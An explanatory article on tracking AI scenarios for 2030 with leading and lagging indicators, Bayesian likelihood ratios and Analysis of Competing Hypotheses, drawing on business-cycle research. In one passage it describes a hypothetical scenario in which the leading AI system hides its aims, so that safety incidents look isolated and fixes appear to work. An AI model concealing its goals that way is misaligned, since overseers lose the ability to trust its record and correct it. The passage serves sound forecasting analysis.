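# Tracking AI Scenarios with Leading and Lagging Indicators

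## Scenarios, forecasts and indicators

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write several contrasting descriptions of how events could go, called scenarios, ask how a policy or an investment would fare in each, and then watch for signs of which scenario is unfolding. Military analysts developed the method in the United States in the 1950s, and large companies took it up around 1970. Since 2023, governments and international bodies have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), where informed people disagree about whether progress to 2030 will stall or carry systems past human ability. The signs that planners watch for are called indicators. Each indicator is observable and defined in advance, and its value is evidence of which scenario is unfolding.

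A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go. People write scenarios to prepare for the future, not necessarily to predict it, but not everyone uses the word this way. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol (2018) reports considerable confusion among scholars and traces the complaint to a 1991 remark that few techniques in futures studies had caused so much confusion.

Unemployment in Britain in 2030 can illustrate the differences between a forecast, a trend projection, a plan and a scenario. An economist who puts a 15% chance on a rate above 8% has made a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, with a probability stated or implied. A trend projection extends the line of past years to 2030, and is only as good as the assumption that the causes of the past trend will continue. A retraining scheme with a budget and a start date is a plan. A scenario might describe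 firms automating most remote jobs from 2029 on, half of the displaced workers finding no new work, and consumer spending falling. Its writer claims that these events are consistent with one another, but does not claim that they will happen.

Scenarios and forecasts overlap somewhat. In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, Millett (2009) counts scenarios as a kind of forecast, since both rest on assumptions and expectations, and argues that some scenario projects should attach probabilities, which most practitioners have refused to do.

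### Kahn and Wack

Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, began the practice of writing scenarios by describing different ways a nuclear war with the Soviet Union might start. In Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn described a scenario as a "hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation. Writing one forced the analyst to deal with details and showed where a critical choice could change the course of events. He denied that scenarios were a tool for prediction.

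Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, adapted the idea for business. According to Millett's history, Wack's scenarios described alternative future states, regardless of the steps leading to them. Scenarios that describe a path are easier to track because they include dated events that either happen on time or don't, while an end state can leave an observer with little to check until late in the period. *AI 2027*, a detailed narrative from 2025, follows Kahn's approach. The scenario sets that governments have written for AI are closer to Wack's, though they include a few dated events.

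Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, thought forecasts dangerous because they are usually about right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail at turning points, when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was for US output to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but output fell by 1.8%.

Shell's first attempt at an alternative, in France, combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether the French government would liberalise the oil market. Wack judged the four resulting scenarios little help for decisions, because they only combined uncertainties that were already obvious. It was more useful to separate what was already settled, which Wack called predetermined elements, from what was still open. For example, heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges means flooding at Rishikesh within two days and at Allahabad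 a few days later. In oil, his team examined the exporting countries one by one and found none with both ample reserves and enough use for the revenue to want to produce at full capacity. Higher prices were therefore certain, though the date remained open. The main 1972 scenarios put the supply crisis in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973.

Wack estimated that at most a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on its 1972 scenarios. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) credit the later sets, which senior leaders took ownership of, with a far deeper effect, though these were perhaps less farsighted.

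### The British scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which works under the government's chief scientific adviser, built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit and later released it as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The team began with five critical uncertainties (capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics), which are factors that matter greatly to the future of AI and that nobody can yet predict. For each, it drew an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team then tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted to keep five.

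They voted for five combinations based on how diverse and informative they looked, rather than how likely they were. The vote eliminated eight others that had passed the coherence test, any of which could still happen.

The revision, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), keeps the method but separates labour displacement from adoption, to distinguish how widely people use AI from how it affects their jobs. It has six axes, each with a scale from 1 to 5. The ends of the scale mark the plausible range for 2030, not absolute limits, so a 1 on capability still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

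| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the headings of the narratives; the radar charts beside them differ by about a point in places. A measure of capability can at best sort the five scenarios into three groups, because two pairs have the same capability score. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy differ mostly in cooperation between nations (5 against 1) and the effect on jobs (2 against 4), so test scores do little to help a department tell them apart.

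### The OECD's scenarios

In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published a narrower set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes only what the most capable systems could do by 2030. Its four scenarios differ in how these systems score on nine abilities, from language to robotic intelligence, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the leading systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. For each scenario the paper also gives a time horizon, the length of task that AI systems would complete more than half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

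| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software tasks, mid-2030 | Problem-solving score, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Doubles once from the 2025 level, then stays flat | 4 hours | 2 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 3 |
| Progress Continues | Doubles at the current rate, about every seven months for software | 24 days | 4 |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over a month | 5 |

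Of the nine abilities, only problem solving and metacognition (a system's grasp of what it does and does not know) have a different score in every scenario. Slows and Continues both score 4 on language. Stalls and Slows both score 2 on physical manipulation, so if robots handle objects no better in 2030 than in 2024, that would not show which of those two scenarios had occurred. The British set has no counterpart to Progress Stalls, because even its lowest capability score assumes substantial progress.

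### Scenarios that overlap and leave gaps

Scenarios are mutually exclusive if no two of them can both come true, and exhaustive if at least one of them must. When a set has both properties, the probabilities add up to 100%, and evidence that lowers the probability of one scenario must raise the combined probability of the others. If the scenarios overlap, two of them can be true at once, and if they leave gaps, all of them can be false. Gaps are the more dangerous fault, because an observer who has ruled out four of five scenarios will be tempted to conclude that the fifth is true.

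The British scenarios are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. GO-Science says the real future will contain elements of each and could move from one to another. Six axes with five possible scores each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 profiles, and the set describes five of them. Hobbs and colleagues say their set is not exhaustive either, and give the example of rapid progress to 2027 followed by a plateau. Their four end states are mutually exclusive at any single date, since problem solving cannot score both 3 and 4, but the path AI actually follows can cross from one scenario to another. Neither group gives probabilities, because GO-Science put likelihood outside the scope of its work and Hobbs and colleagues thought the uncertainty too great.

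Adding "something else" to either list would make it exhaustive but would not help much, since nobody can say what the world would look like under "something else".

Timing also makes the scenarios harder to tell apart. In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, so rapid progress in 2026 or 2027 is not evidence against it, despite its name.

A practical way round these faults is to track the axes and use the scenarios only as reference points. If labour displacement is divided into three bands, for example 2 or below, 3, and 4 or above, every possible score falls into exactly one of them. Suppose an analyst in 2030 scores capability at 4, distribution at 2, security at 3, adoption at 3, displacement at 2 and cooperation at 1. No scenario has that profile. Adding up the differences on the six axes, Transformation Economy and Take-Off tie as the nearest at 7 points each, followed by Open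 Frontier and Augmented Growth at 9 and Slow Burn at 10. Counting displacement twice would break the tie in favour of Transformation Economy, while counting distribution twice would favour Take-Off. The six scores are more informative than either scenario name because they show that AI is strong, rivalry between states is fierce, and most jobs have so far survived.

GO-Science's distribution axis combines how many companies lead, how far open models trail closed ones, and what access costs, so a single score can mislead. The Transformation Economy scenario scores 1, the end defined partly by high costs, yet AI in that scenario is affordable for most applications. The 28 sub-uncertainties that GO-Science lists under its six axes are usually easier to measure. Reading the axes separately also guards against the scenarios' assumption that higher capability generally brings higher adoption. GO-Science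 acknowledges that the two could diverge.

### Detail and probability

A scenario with six scores contains six claims, and a full narrative contains dozens. Adding a claim can never raise the probability that the whole scenario comes true, because every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). People often intuitively judge the more detailed scenario to be more likely. This error is called the conjunction fallacy, and the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published a long series of experiments on it in 1983.

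Experts can also judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Their average (a geometric mean) was 0.14%. The others estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. They averaged 0.47%, more than three times as much, although the pair cannot be more likely. The invasion supplies a cause for the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely the suspension would be given an invasion, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for the pair.

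The same arithmetic applies to Transformation Economy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that capability reaches that scenario's level by 2030. If it does, there is a 40% chance that two US companies hold nearly all of the market. If both happen, there is a 50% chance that AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers. If all three happen, there is a 60% chance that international cooperation falls to the lowest level on its scale. None of these seems far-fetched, but the chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6%.

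Many managers at Shell wanted to believe that oil supply would keep up with demand, so Wack's team described what would have to happen for it to do so. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves. If three such provinces were independent, the chance of all three succeeding would be 2.7%. The scenario also required that producing countries deplete their oil as consumers wished, and that no war or accident create a need for spare capacity. The planners called it the "three-miracles" scenario, and it helped to persuade managers that disruption was coming.

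Rewording the question can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. They found that 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second question. Asking "how many of the 100 participants" instead cut that share to 25%, and also asking for the number of men over 55 cut it to 11%. A scenario team could similarly ask in how many of 100 futures each element occurs, before anyone judges the whole story.

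When tracking a scenario, it is better to score its elements one at a time, because one detail being right or wrong does not settle whether the others are right. A vague scenario is less likely to be wrong than a detailed one, but it gives an observer very little to check. Similarly, a forecast of inflation between 3% and 12% is less likely to fail than one of 6% to 9%, but it may be less useful to the person who receives it.

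### What an indicator must have

GO-Science asks users of its scenarios how they would know they were moving towards one of them, and what they would need to measure. A usable indicator has a data source, a date, a stated link between each value and a scenario, and a definition precise enough that two people would record the same value.

The OECD's figure for software tasks has all of these. It measures the length of task, in expert working time, that AI systems complete more than half the time. The data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, the date is mid-2030, and the link is the range of values from 4 hours to over a month. An indicator of this kind can quickly contradict a scenario. GO-Science cites METR's measurement for February 2026 as 12 hours, three times what Progress Stalls allows for 2030, only four months after Hobbs and colleagues' evidence cut-off. The Stalls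 figure implies a 2025 level of about two hours, and getting from there to 12 would have taken about 18 months at the pace of Progress Continues. The measurement therefore rules out a plateau at 4 hours, at least for software, but not one at some higher level. It has no direct bearing on the other abilities, such as social interaction or handling objects.

The link between an indicator and a scenario is the hardest part to get right. In Take-Off, the leading AI system hides its aims, so incidents look isolated and repairs appear to work. The count of reported safety incidents could therefore be similar to the count in Augmented Growth, where repairs do work and security scores 5. The count would have a clear definition, a source and a date, but an observer in Take-Off who took a low count as a sign of Augmented Growth would be badly wrong. Labour displacement would distinguish the two scenarios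 better, because it scores 2 in one and 5 in the other.

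## What makes an indicator leading or lagging

Labour displacement distinguishes Take-Off from Augmented Growth well, but only after people have lost their jobs, so a government that wants a warning needs an indicator that changes earlier. An indicator is leading if it changes before a named outcome, coincident if it changes at about the same time, and lagging if it changes only after the outcome has begun. An indicator can therefore be classified only in relation to a specific outcome.

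Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the event it is compared with. Suppose a company shows in March that its AI system can close a firm's monthly accounts without help. The demonstration leads any loss of bookkeeping jobs, perhaps by years, but lags the research behind the system, which the company may have finished the previous autumn. For an auditor worried about fraud, it roughly coincides with the risk, since a system that can keep books can probably falsify them too.

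### Origins in business-cycle research

Economists developed the distinction to track recessions. In 1937 the US economy, four years into its recovery from the Great Depression, fell into another steep slump. Moore (1983) recounts in *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* that the Treasury Secretary asked the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, which statistics would best show when the slump was ending. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns produced a list in six weeks. The recovery began in June 1938, a month after the list came out, and the list's leading series gave the first signs of it.

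In *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, a reprint of their 1938 report, Mitchell and Burns (1961) had to date each recovery before they could tell which series led it. They checked trade press reports from the time against the statistics, then chose the month around which the upturns in different activities clustered. A series' lead or lag was the number of months between its own upturn and that month. They examined 487 series and kept 71. Their ideal indicator would cover at least fifty years, move smoothly, and lead every recovery by the same interval, preferably six months. No series came close to this ideal, and every long series that usually led sometimes lagged. They therefore thought it unsafe to judge from a few series and advised using many from different parts of the economy.

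Moore and Shiskin (1967) made the choice of series more explicit in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*. They classed a series as leading if its median lead was at least two months and it had led too often for chance to be a likely explanation. Lagging series had to pass the same test for lags, and most turns in a coincident series had to fall within three months of the economy's. They then scored each series out of 100 on six criteria. The last column gives their scores for new orders of durable goods, such as machinery and cars.

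| Criterion | Weight | What it asks | Durable-goods orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | 20% | Does the activity have an understood role in the cycle, and how much of the economy does the series cover? | 75 |
| Statistical adequacy | 20% | Are the figures reliable and comparable over a long period? | 72 |
| Conformity | 20% | Has the series risen in expansions and fallen in recessions? | 88 |
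| Consistent timing | 20% | Has it led (or lagged) in the same way at successive turns? | 84 |
| Currency | 10% | How soon do the figures come out? | 80 |
| Smoothness | 10% | How likely is a change of direction to mark a real turn? | 60 |

The weighted average is 78, one of the higher scores. Yet the orders turned down a median of eight months before the economy did and turned up only two months before it, and the leads before downturns varied so much that the series earned no points for consistency at downturns. Across 120 series, timing had the lowest average score of the six criteria, at 48. The Conference Board, a business research group, took over the official US indexes in 1995, according to its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*, and still uses all six criteria to choose components (The Conference Board, 2014).

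The classes held up on new data. Moore took 21 series that he had classified in 1950 from records ending in 1938 and followed them through the six business cycles between 1948 and 1975. In the later period, 75% of their turns fell in the expected class, compared with 77% in the earlier one. Individual series held up less well. Corporate profits moved from the coincident group to the leading one, and railway freight fell behind the economy as trucks took over its traffic. Mitchell and Burns had included inner tube production, which was sensitive to car sales and tyre repairs until tubeless tyres made it irrelevant.

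A series that lags one turn in the economy can lead the next. Bond yields, for example, appeared at both the top and the bottom of the 1938 list. Falling yields come before a recovery because they make borrowing cheaper, and rising yields come after it because firms want more loans. *When Lagging Indicators Lead* (Moore, 1983) shows that the whole lagging group behaves this way. Between 1885 and 1975, upturns in the lagging series came before downturns in the leading series by an average of 17 months, or ten excluding three unusually long expansions. This is probably because rising interest rates, costs and inventories discourage new orders and investment.

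AI offers much less history to learn from. Moore and Shiskin warn about short records. In their example, unemployment among married men appeared to lead downturns by an average of 15 months, but the series covered only two downturns, with leads of 19 and 11 months. Longer unemployment series put the typical lead nearer four months. Nobody has yet observed the full sequence from AI investment to widespread job losses, so there are no past leads to average. The case for calling an AI indicator leading therefore has to rest mostly on an account of what causes what.

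### The chain from investment to jobs

In the usual account, AI develops and affects the economy through a chain of steps. Investment pays for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. With more compute and better methods, developers build more capable systems. Other firms adopt these systems, which changes productivity and jobs. A measure of any step tends to lead later steps and lag earlier ones.

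| Step | What an observer could measure | Leads | Lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Spending on research, talent and chips | New compute | Investors' expectations |
| Compute | Chips in operation, size of training runs | Capability | Orders for chips |
| Capability | Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks | Adoption | Research and training |
| Adoption | Share of firms that use AI in regular work | Productivity and job changes | The release of capable systems |
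| Productivity and jobs | Output per hour, employment, wages | Claims for benefits, changes in tax revenue | Adoption |

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, the economist Korinek (2023) proposes four groups of indicators that cover most of this chain: technological benchmarks, investment, adoption, and macroeconomic and labour market trends. He intends them to show which of three scenarios is unfolding. In one, AI boosts productivity much as earlier technologies did. In the other two, AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), arrives within 20 years or within five.

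Korinek calls all four groups of indicators leading, even though he expects the macroeconomic effects to become visible only "eventually". The label makes sense if the outcome is AGI, because productivity could rise for years before AI can do all human work, but not if the outcome is the first wave of job losses. Wages may be a poor guide even to AGI. In the economic model that Korinek uses, they rise at first in all three scenarios and collapse only when the economy is close to AGI. A finance ministry that saw wages rising in, say, the third year of the fastest scenario could not distinguish that scenario from business as usual from wages alone. Output is a more useful indicator than wages because it grows much faster in the two AGI scenarios.

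A year later, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) gave a different list: research breakthroughs, product releases, deployment across the economy, and financial markets. It no longer treats productivity and labour statistics as a separate group, and it adds research breakthroughs, which come before any product. Share prices and interest rates can move before all the other indicators because investors trade on what they expect. This is also a weakness, because a rise in chip makers' shares is evidence of what investors believe about AI, and Korinek notes that markets are noisy and prone to booms and busts.

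The chain also loops back. AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors (research automation), and revenue from adoption can fund the next round of investment. That revenue is a lagging indicator for one generation of systems and a leading indicator for the next, much as bond yields are for recessions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) distinguishes three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people use it widely, and then it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. How long each step takes is very uncertain. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

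The RAND report compares two precedents for the length of the gaps. After US factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to follow, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the first figure measures the time from early adoption to productivity gains, while the second measures how quickly people tried a new product, which is little evidence of how quickly firms will reorganise their work around AI. A better reason to doubt the electrical precedent is that, as Sarma and colleagues point out, software spreads through existing networks and sufficiently capable AI systems might help with their own deployment. If so, a rise in a capability score that would once have preceded economic effects by ten years might precede them by only two.

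### Three delays

Whether a sign comes early enough depends on three delays. The causal delay is the time between the change in the indicator and the outcome. The measurement and publication delay is the time between that change and the moment an observer can know about it. The response time is how long it then takes to decide on a response and put it in place. What remains is the margin:

margin = causal delay − measurement and publication delay − response time

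If the margin is negative, the response comes too late by that amount.

Delays in measuring an indicator can use up much of its lead. Moore and Shiskin compared the hiring rate in manufacturing with a broader count of job placements. The hiring rate turned a median of four months earlier, but it was erratic and was published later. Smoothing it with a three-month average delayed the signal by one month and waiting for publication delayed it by another, which cut the lead to two months. After these adjustments, the hiring rate was still ahead at five of nine turns but behind at two. With AI the delay can be longer, because a company may have a capability for months before anyone outside can test it.

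Response time is easier to overlook, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the indicator. Suppose a labour ministry finds that advertisements for junior office jobs fall nine months before layoffs begin. It wants a wage-insurance scheme, which would pay people who have to take worse-paid work part of the difference. Passing the law, building the payment system and hiring staff takes two years. Even if the ministry sees the fall in advertisements on the day it happens, the margin is 9 − 0 − 24 = −15 months. If the figures take two months to come out, the margin is −17 months. The indicator is therefore useless for protecting the first people to lose their jobs, however accurate it is.

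The ministry could look for an earlier sign, with a causal delay of at least 26 months, which probably means watching what AI systems can do instead of whom firms are hiring. It could also do most of the work in advance. If it passes the law and builds the payment system now, leaving only four months of work for later, the same advertisements give a margin of 9 − 2 − 4 = 3 months. Or it could use the advertisements to trigger a quicker response, such as extending existing unemployment benefits, provided that takes seven months or less.

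No single lead time is right for every purpose. Moore and Shiskin mentioned the argument that three months is too short to organise a response to a recession and thirty is too long to help plan one, and they gave no points for length of lead when scoring indicators. They preferred using several indicators together, with leads of perhaps 24, 12 and 6 months, so that policymakers could prepare in stages as the signals arrived.

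### Earliness and reliability

Early signs are usually less reliable because more has to happen between the sign and the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surge in investment produces a matching rise in compute 90% of the time, the extra compute yields much more capable systems 80% of the time, firms then widely adopt those systems 70% of the time, and wide adoption causes large job losses 50% of the time. An observer who has seen only the investment should put the chance of job losses by this route at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 25%. An observer who waits until adoption is widespread can put the chance at 50%, but has less time to act.

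Observers can also make a signal more reliable by requiring more evidence before they react, though this means reacting later. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index November 2025* (2025) uses a rule that signals a recession only if the weakness over six months is both broad and deep. An index of how widely the decline has spread among the components must be at or below 50 on a scale of 100, and the leading index as a whole must be falling at an annual rate of more than 4.3%. The rule screens out dips that are shallow or confined to a few components, but it can delay the signal when one condition is met before the other.

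Lagging indicators are not always more reliable, though. Moore's lagging series seldom signalled a recession or recovery that did not happen, but between 1948 and 1975 they missed 27% of the turns that did, compared with 6% for his leading series. Recessions had become milder, and four of the five lagging series were measured in current dollars, so inflation kept pushing them up while the economy shrank. Total employment could fail as an AI indicator in a similar way, because it might keep rising with the population while office workers lose their jobs to AI.

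An early sign is most reliable when its cause is already in place and the outcome is only one step away. In Wack's Ganges example, monsoon rain is a very reliable sign of a flood because little can intervene between the two. Similarly, a nearly finished data centre with its chips already delivered makes new compute within the year close to certain, but it doesn't make job losses certain, because each later step between new compute and job losses can still fail.

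### Which policies can wait

Sarma and colleagues use the stages to argue that different policies should respond to different evidence. Security policy should respond to demonstrated capability. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy access to it. Governments therefore need to test systems before release rather than wait for wide use, and testing takes technical skill and trusted access to the developers. Demonstrated capability is not quite enough evidence, because practical obstacles also affect whether an attacker gains from it. But Sarma and colleagues think security planners should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building the means of testing too early is a much smaller mistake than not having them when they are needed.

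They argue that economic adjustment can follow observed effects, because job losses, wages and productivity are measurable, and if disruption unfolds over years, a government has time to see it and respond in proportion. They put support for research, infrastructure and talent in neither group. They think it should continue whatever anyone believes about timelines, because such investments take years to mature and stopping and starting them is costly.

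The advice on economic adjustment has an important caveat, which is that the means of responding must exist beforehand. Room in the budget for more generous unemployment insurance, places on retraining courses, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years of legislative and administrative work. As the labour ministry's arithmetic shows, waiting for layoffs is reasonable only if enough preparation has been done that the rest of the response can take effect before much harm occurs.

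Even then, the argument holds only if disruption is gradual. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AI rapidly automated a wide range of cognitive work, retraining might not be enough, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. Their list of observable effects also includes wages, which in Korinek's model keep rising until shortly before they collapse. A government that waited for wages to fall could therefore see the signal only as the crisis began. It would be safer to tie preparation to capability and adoption, and to use job losses only to decide when payments begin.

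## How strongly a sign favours one scenario over another

Even an indicator that changes early and comes from a reliable source is useless for choosing between scenarios if it would have changed the same way in all of them. A government that ties its preparations to AI capability and adoption therefore needs to know which results are much more likely in one scenario than in another.

Diagnosticity is how much more probable an observation is under one scenario than under another. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the observation if scenario A is true by its probability if scenario B is true. A ratio of 1 favours neither scenario, a ratio of 10 favours A strongly, and a ratio of 0.1 favours B just as strongly.

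Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, turns this ratio into a change of opinion. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of A divided by the probability of B:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

If someone thinks scenarios A and B are equally likely, and then sees a sign that is four times as probable under A as under B, they should now think A is four times as likely as B.

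### A worked example

Suppose an analyst divides the possible futures of AI to 2030 into three scenarios, exactly one of which will happen. In Stall, progress nearly stops. In Continue, it keeps its present pace. In Accelerate, it speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the research. The analyst's starting probabilities, or priors, are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively. One possible sign is record capital spending by AI companies, mostly on data centres and chips. Another is that some agreed measure of research automation doubles within a year. All the numbers are illustrative.

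| | Stall | Continue | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Chance of record capital spending | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Probability after record spending | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Chance that research automation doubles | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Probability after a doubling | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

For record spending, the analyst multiplies each scenario's prior by the chance of record spending in that scenario, which gives 0.12, 0.45 and 0.285. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.855, which is the overall chance of record spending, gives new probabilities close to the priors. For a doubling of research automation, the same priors give products of 0.004, 0.1 and 0.21, which sum to 0.314. Dividing by that sum raises Accelerate from 0.30 to 0.67 and lowers Stall to about 0.01.

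The reason is easier to see in odds form. The odds of Accelerate over Continue start at 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Record spending has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06, so it raises the odds only to 0.63. A doubling has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, so it raises the odds from 0.6 to 2.1. The same doubling has a ratio of 35 for Accelerate over Stall. The strength of a sign therefore depends on which two scenarios the analyst compares.

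The most disputable figure is the 0.2 chance of a doubling under Continue. Sarma and colleagues expect measures of AI's contribution to AI research to give the most direct evidence about takeoff, but they caution that more automation may be needed just to keep up the current pace. Someone persuaded by this might raise the 0.2 to 0.5. The ratio would then fall to 1.4, and a doubling would leave Accelerate at 0.45, behind Continue at 0.54. Two people who disagree about what a doubling would mean can trace their disagreement to this one number.

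### Signs that fit, and signs that are missing

Record spending is much weaker evidence for Accelerate than a doubling of research automation is. It is more likely under Accelerate, at 95% compared with 70%, but it is nearly as likely under Continue. A sign can also strongly favour a scenario in which it is unlikely. If a company has a 5% chance of handing a whole research programme to AI systems next year under Accelerate, and a 0.5% chance under Continue, seeing it happen would multiply the odds of Accelerate over Continue by ten.

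Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he compares weak evidence to a high temperature, which helps a doctor tell that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. He thought analysts usually pick the answer they suspect is right, look for information that supports it, and overlook that most of what they find supports the other answers too.

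If seeing a sign should raise the probability of a scenario, not seeing it should lower that probability, though not necessarily by the same amount. In the worked example, the chance that spending does not reach a record is 0.4 under Stall, 0.1 under Continue and 0.05 under Accelerate. If spending falls short, the probability of Stall rises from 0.20 to 0.55. An analyst who had stopped following capital spending because records barely changed the probabilities would have missed this. If research automation fails to double, the probability of Accelerate falls from 0.30 to 0.13.

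All this assumes that the observer would notice the sign if it occurred. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, after US intelligence agencies had reported no indication of a test in the near term. As Heuer points out, if India was planning tests and hiding the preparations, the agencies should have expected to see nothing. He advises anyone about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask first whether evidence would be visible if the claim were true.

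Research automation raises the same problem, because most of the data belongs to the companies. Suppose that in any scenario a company would publish a doubling only one time in five. A published doubling would still favour Accelerate over Continue by 3.5 to 1, because secrecy reduces the chance of seeing one by the same factor in both scenarios. But silence would lower the probability of Accelerate only from 0.30 to 0.28. If companies were more secretive under Accelerate than under Continue, a published doubling would also be weaker evidence for Accelerate.

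### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Heuer turned these ideas into a procedure, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). A group of analysts lists every reasonable hypothesis, including any that lacks evidence but that nothing has disproved. They then list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but do not. They put the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, and work along each row, marking whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis. Applied to the three AI scenarios, part of a matrix might look like this:

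| Evidence | Stall | Continue | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record capital spending | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Average wages rise | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Research automation doubles in a year | Very inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The analysts delete the first two rows, which don't help distinguish between the hypotheses. They then work down each column, trying to reject the hypothesis rather than confirm it. Accelerate has the least evidence against it, so they provisionally rank it first. They check how much the ranking depends on a few critical items, report how likely each hypothesis is, and name future events that would change their minds.

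Working along the rows is the most useful part, because it makes an analyst compare scenarios on each piece of evidence. The ranking rule is harder to defend because it leaves out the priors. If an analyst had started with priors of 0.2 for Stall, 0.7 for Continue and 0.1 for Accelerate, a doubling of research automation would leave Continue at 0.65 and Accelerate at 0.33, but the matrix would be the same and would still rank Accelerate first.

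Heuer called the count of inconsistencies a rough ranking and wrote that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision. He also suggested that in some cases analysts could fill each cell with the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule requires these same probabilities, so the analyst would only have to supply the priors.

### Does the method improve judgement?

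In January 2000 Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that ACH had a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). After the September 2001 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques. ACH became one of the best known, although researchers had done little to test it.

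Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, ran a randomised experiment with 50 British analysts, who averaged 14 months' experience. Half trained in ACH and then used it on a problem. The other half worked on the same problem however they liked and trained afterwards.

The problem was to judge which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the captive, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. For example, the captive was under 40, like 90% of the Conda and Dengo tribes but only 10% of the other two. This fact is strong evidence against the other two tribes but does not help distinguish Conda from Dengo. The Dengo made up 45% of the population and the Conda 30%. If the 12 facts are treated as independent within each tribe, together they multiply the odds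 of Conda over Dengo by 2.25. The correct answer was therefore Conda, with a probability of 46%, compared with 31% for Dengo.

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the written working of the same 50 analysts, so it adds detail about how they reasoned but is not a second independent test.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH | Source |
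|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 | Mandel and colleagues |
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% | Mandel and colleagues |
| Correlation between ratings of each fact's usefulness and its true usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 | Mandel and colleagues |
| Analysts who used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 | Dhami and colleagues |
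| Analysts who chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 | Dhami and colleagues |

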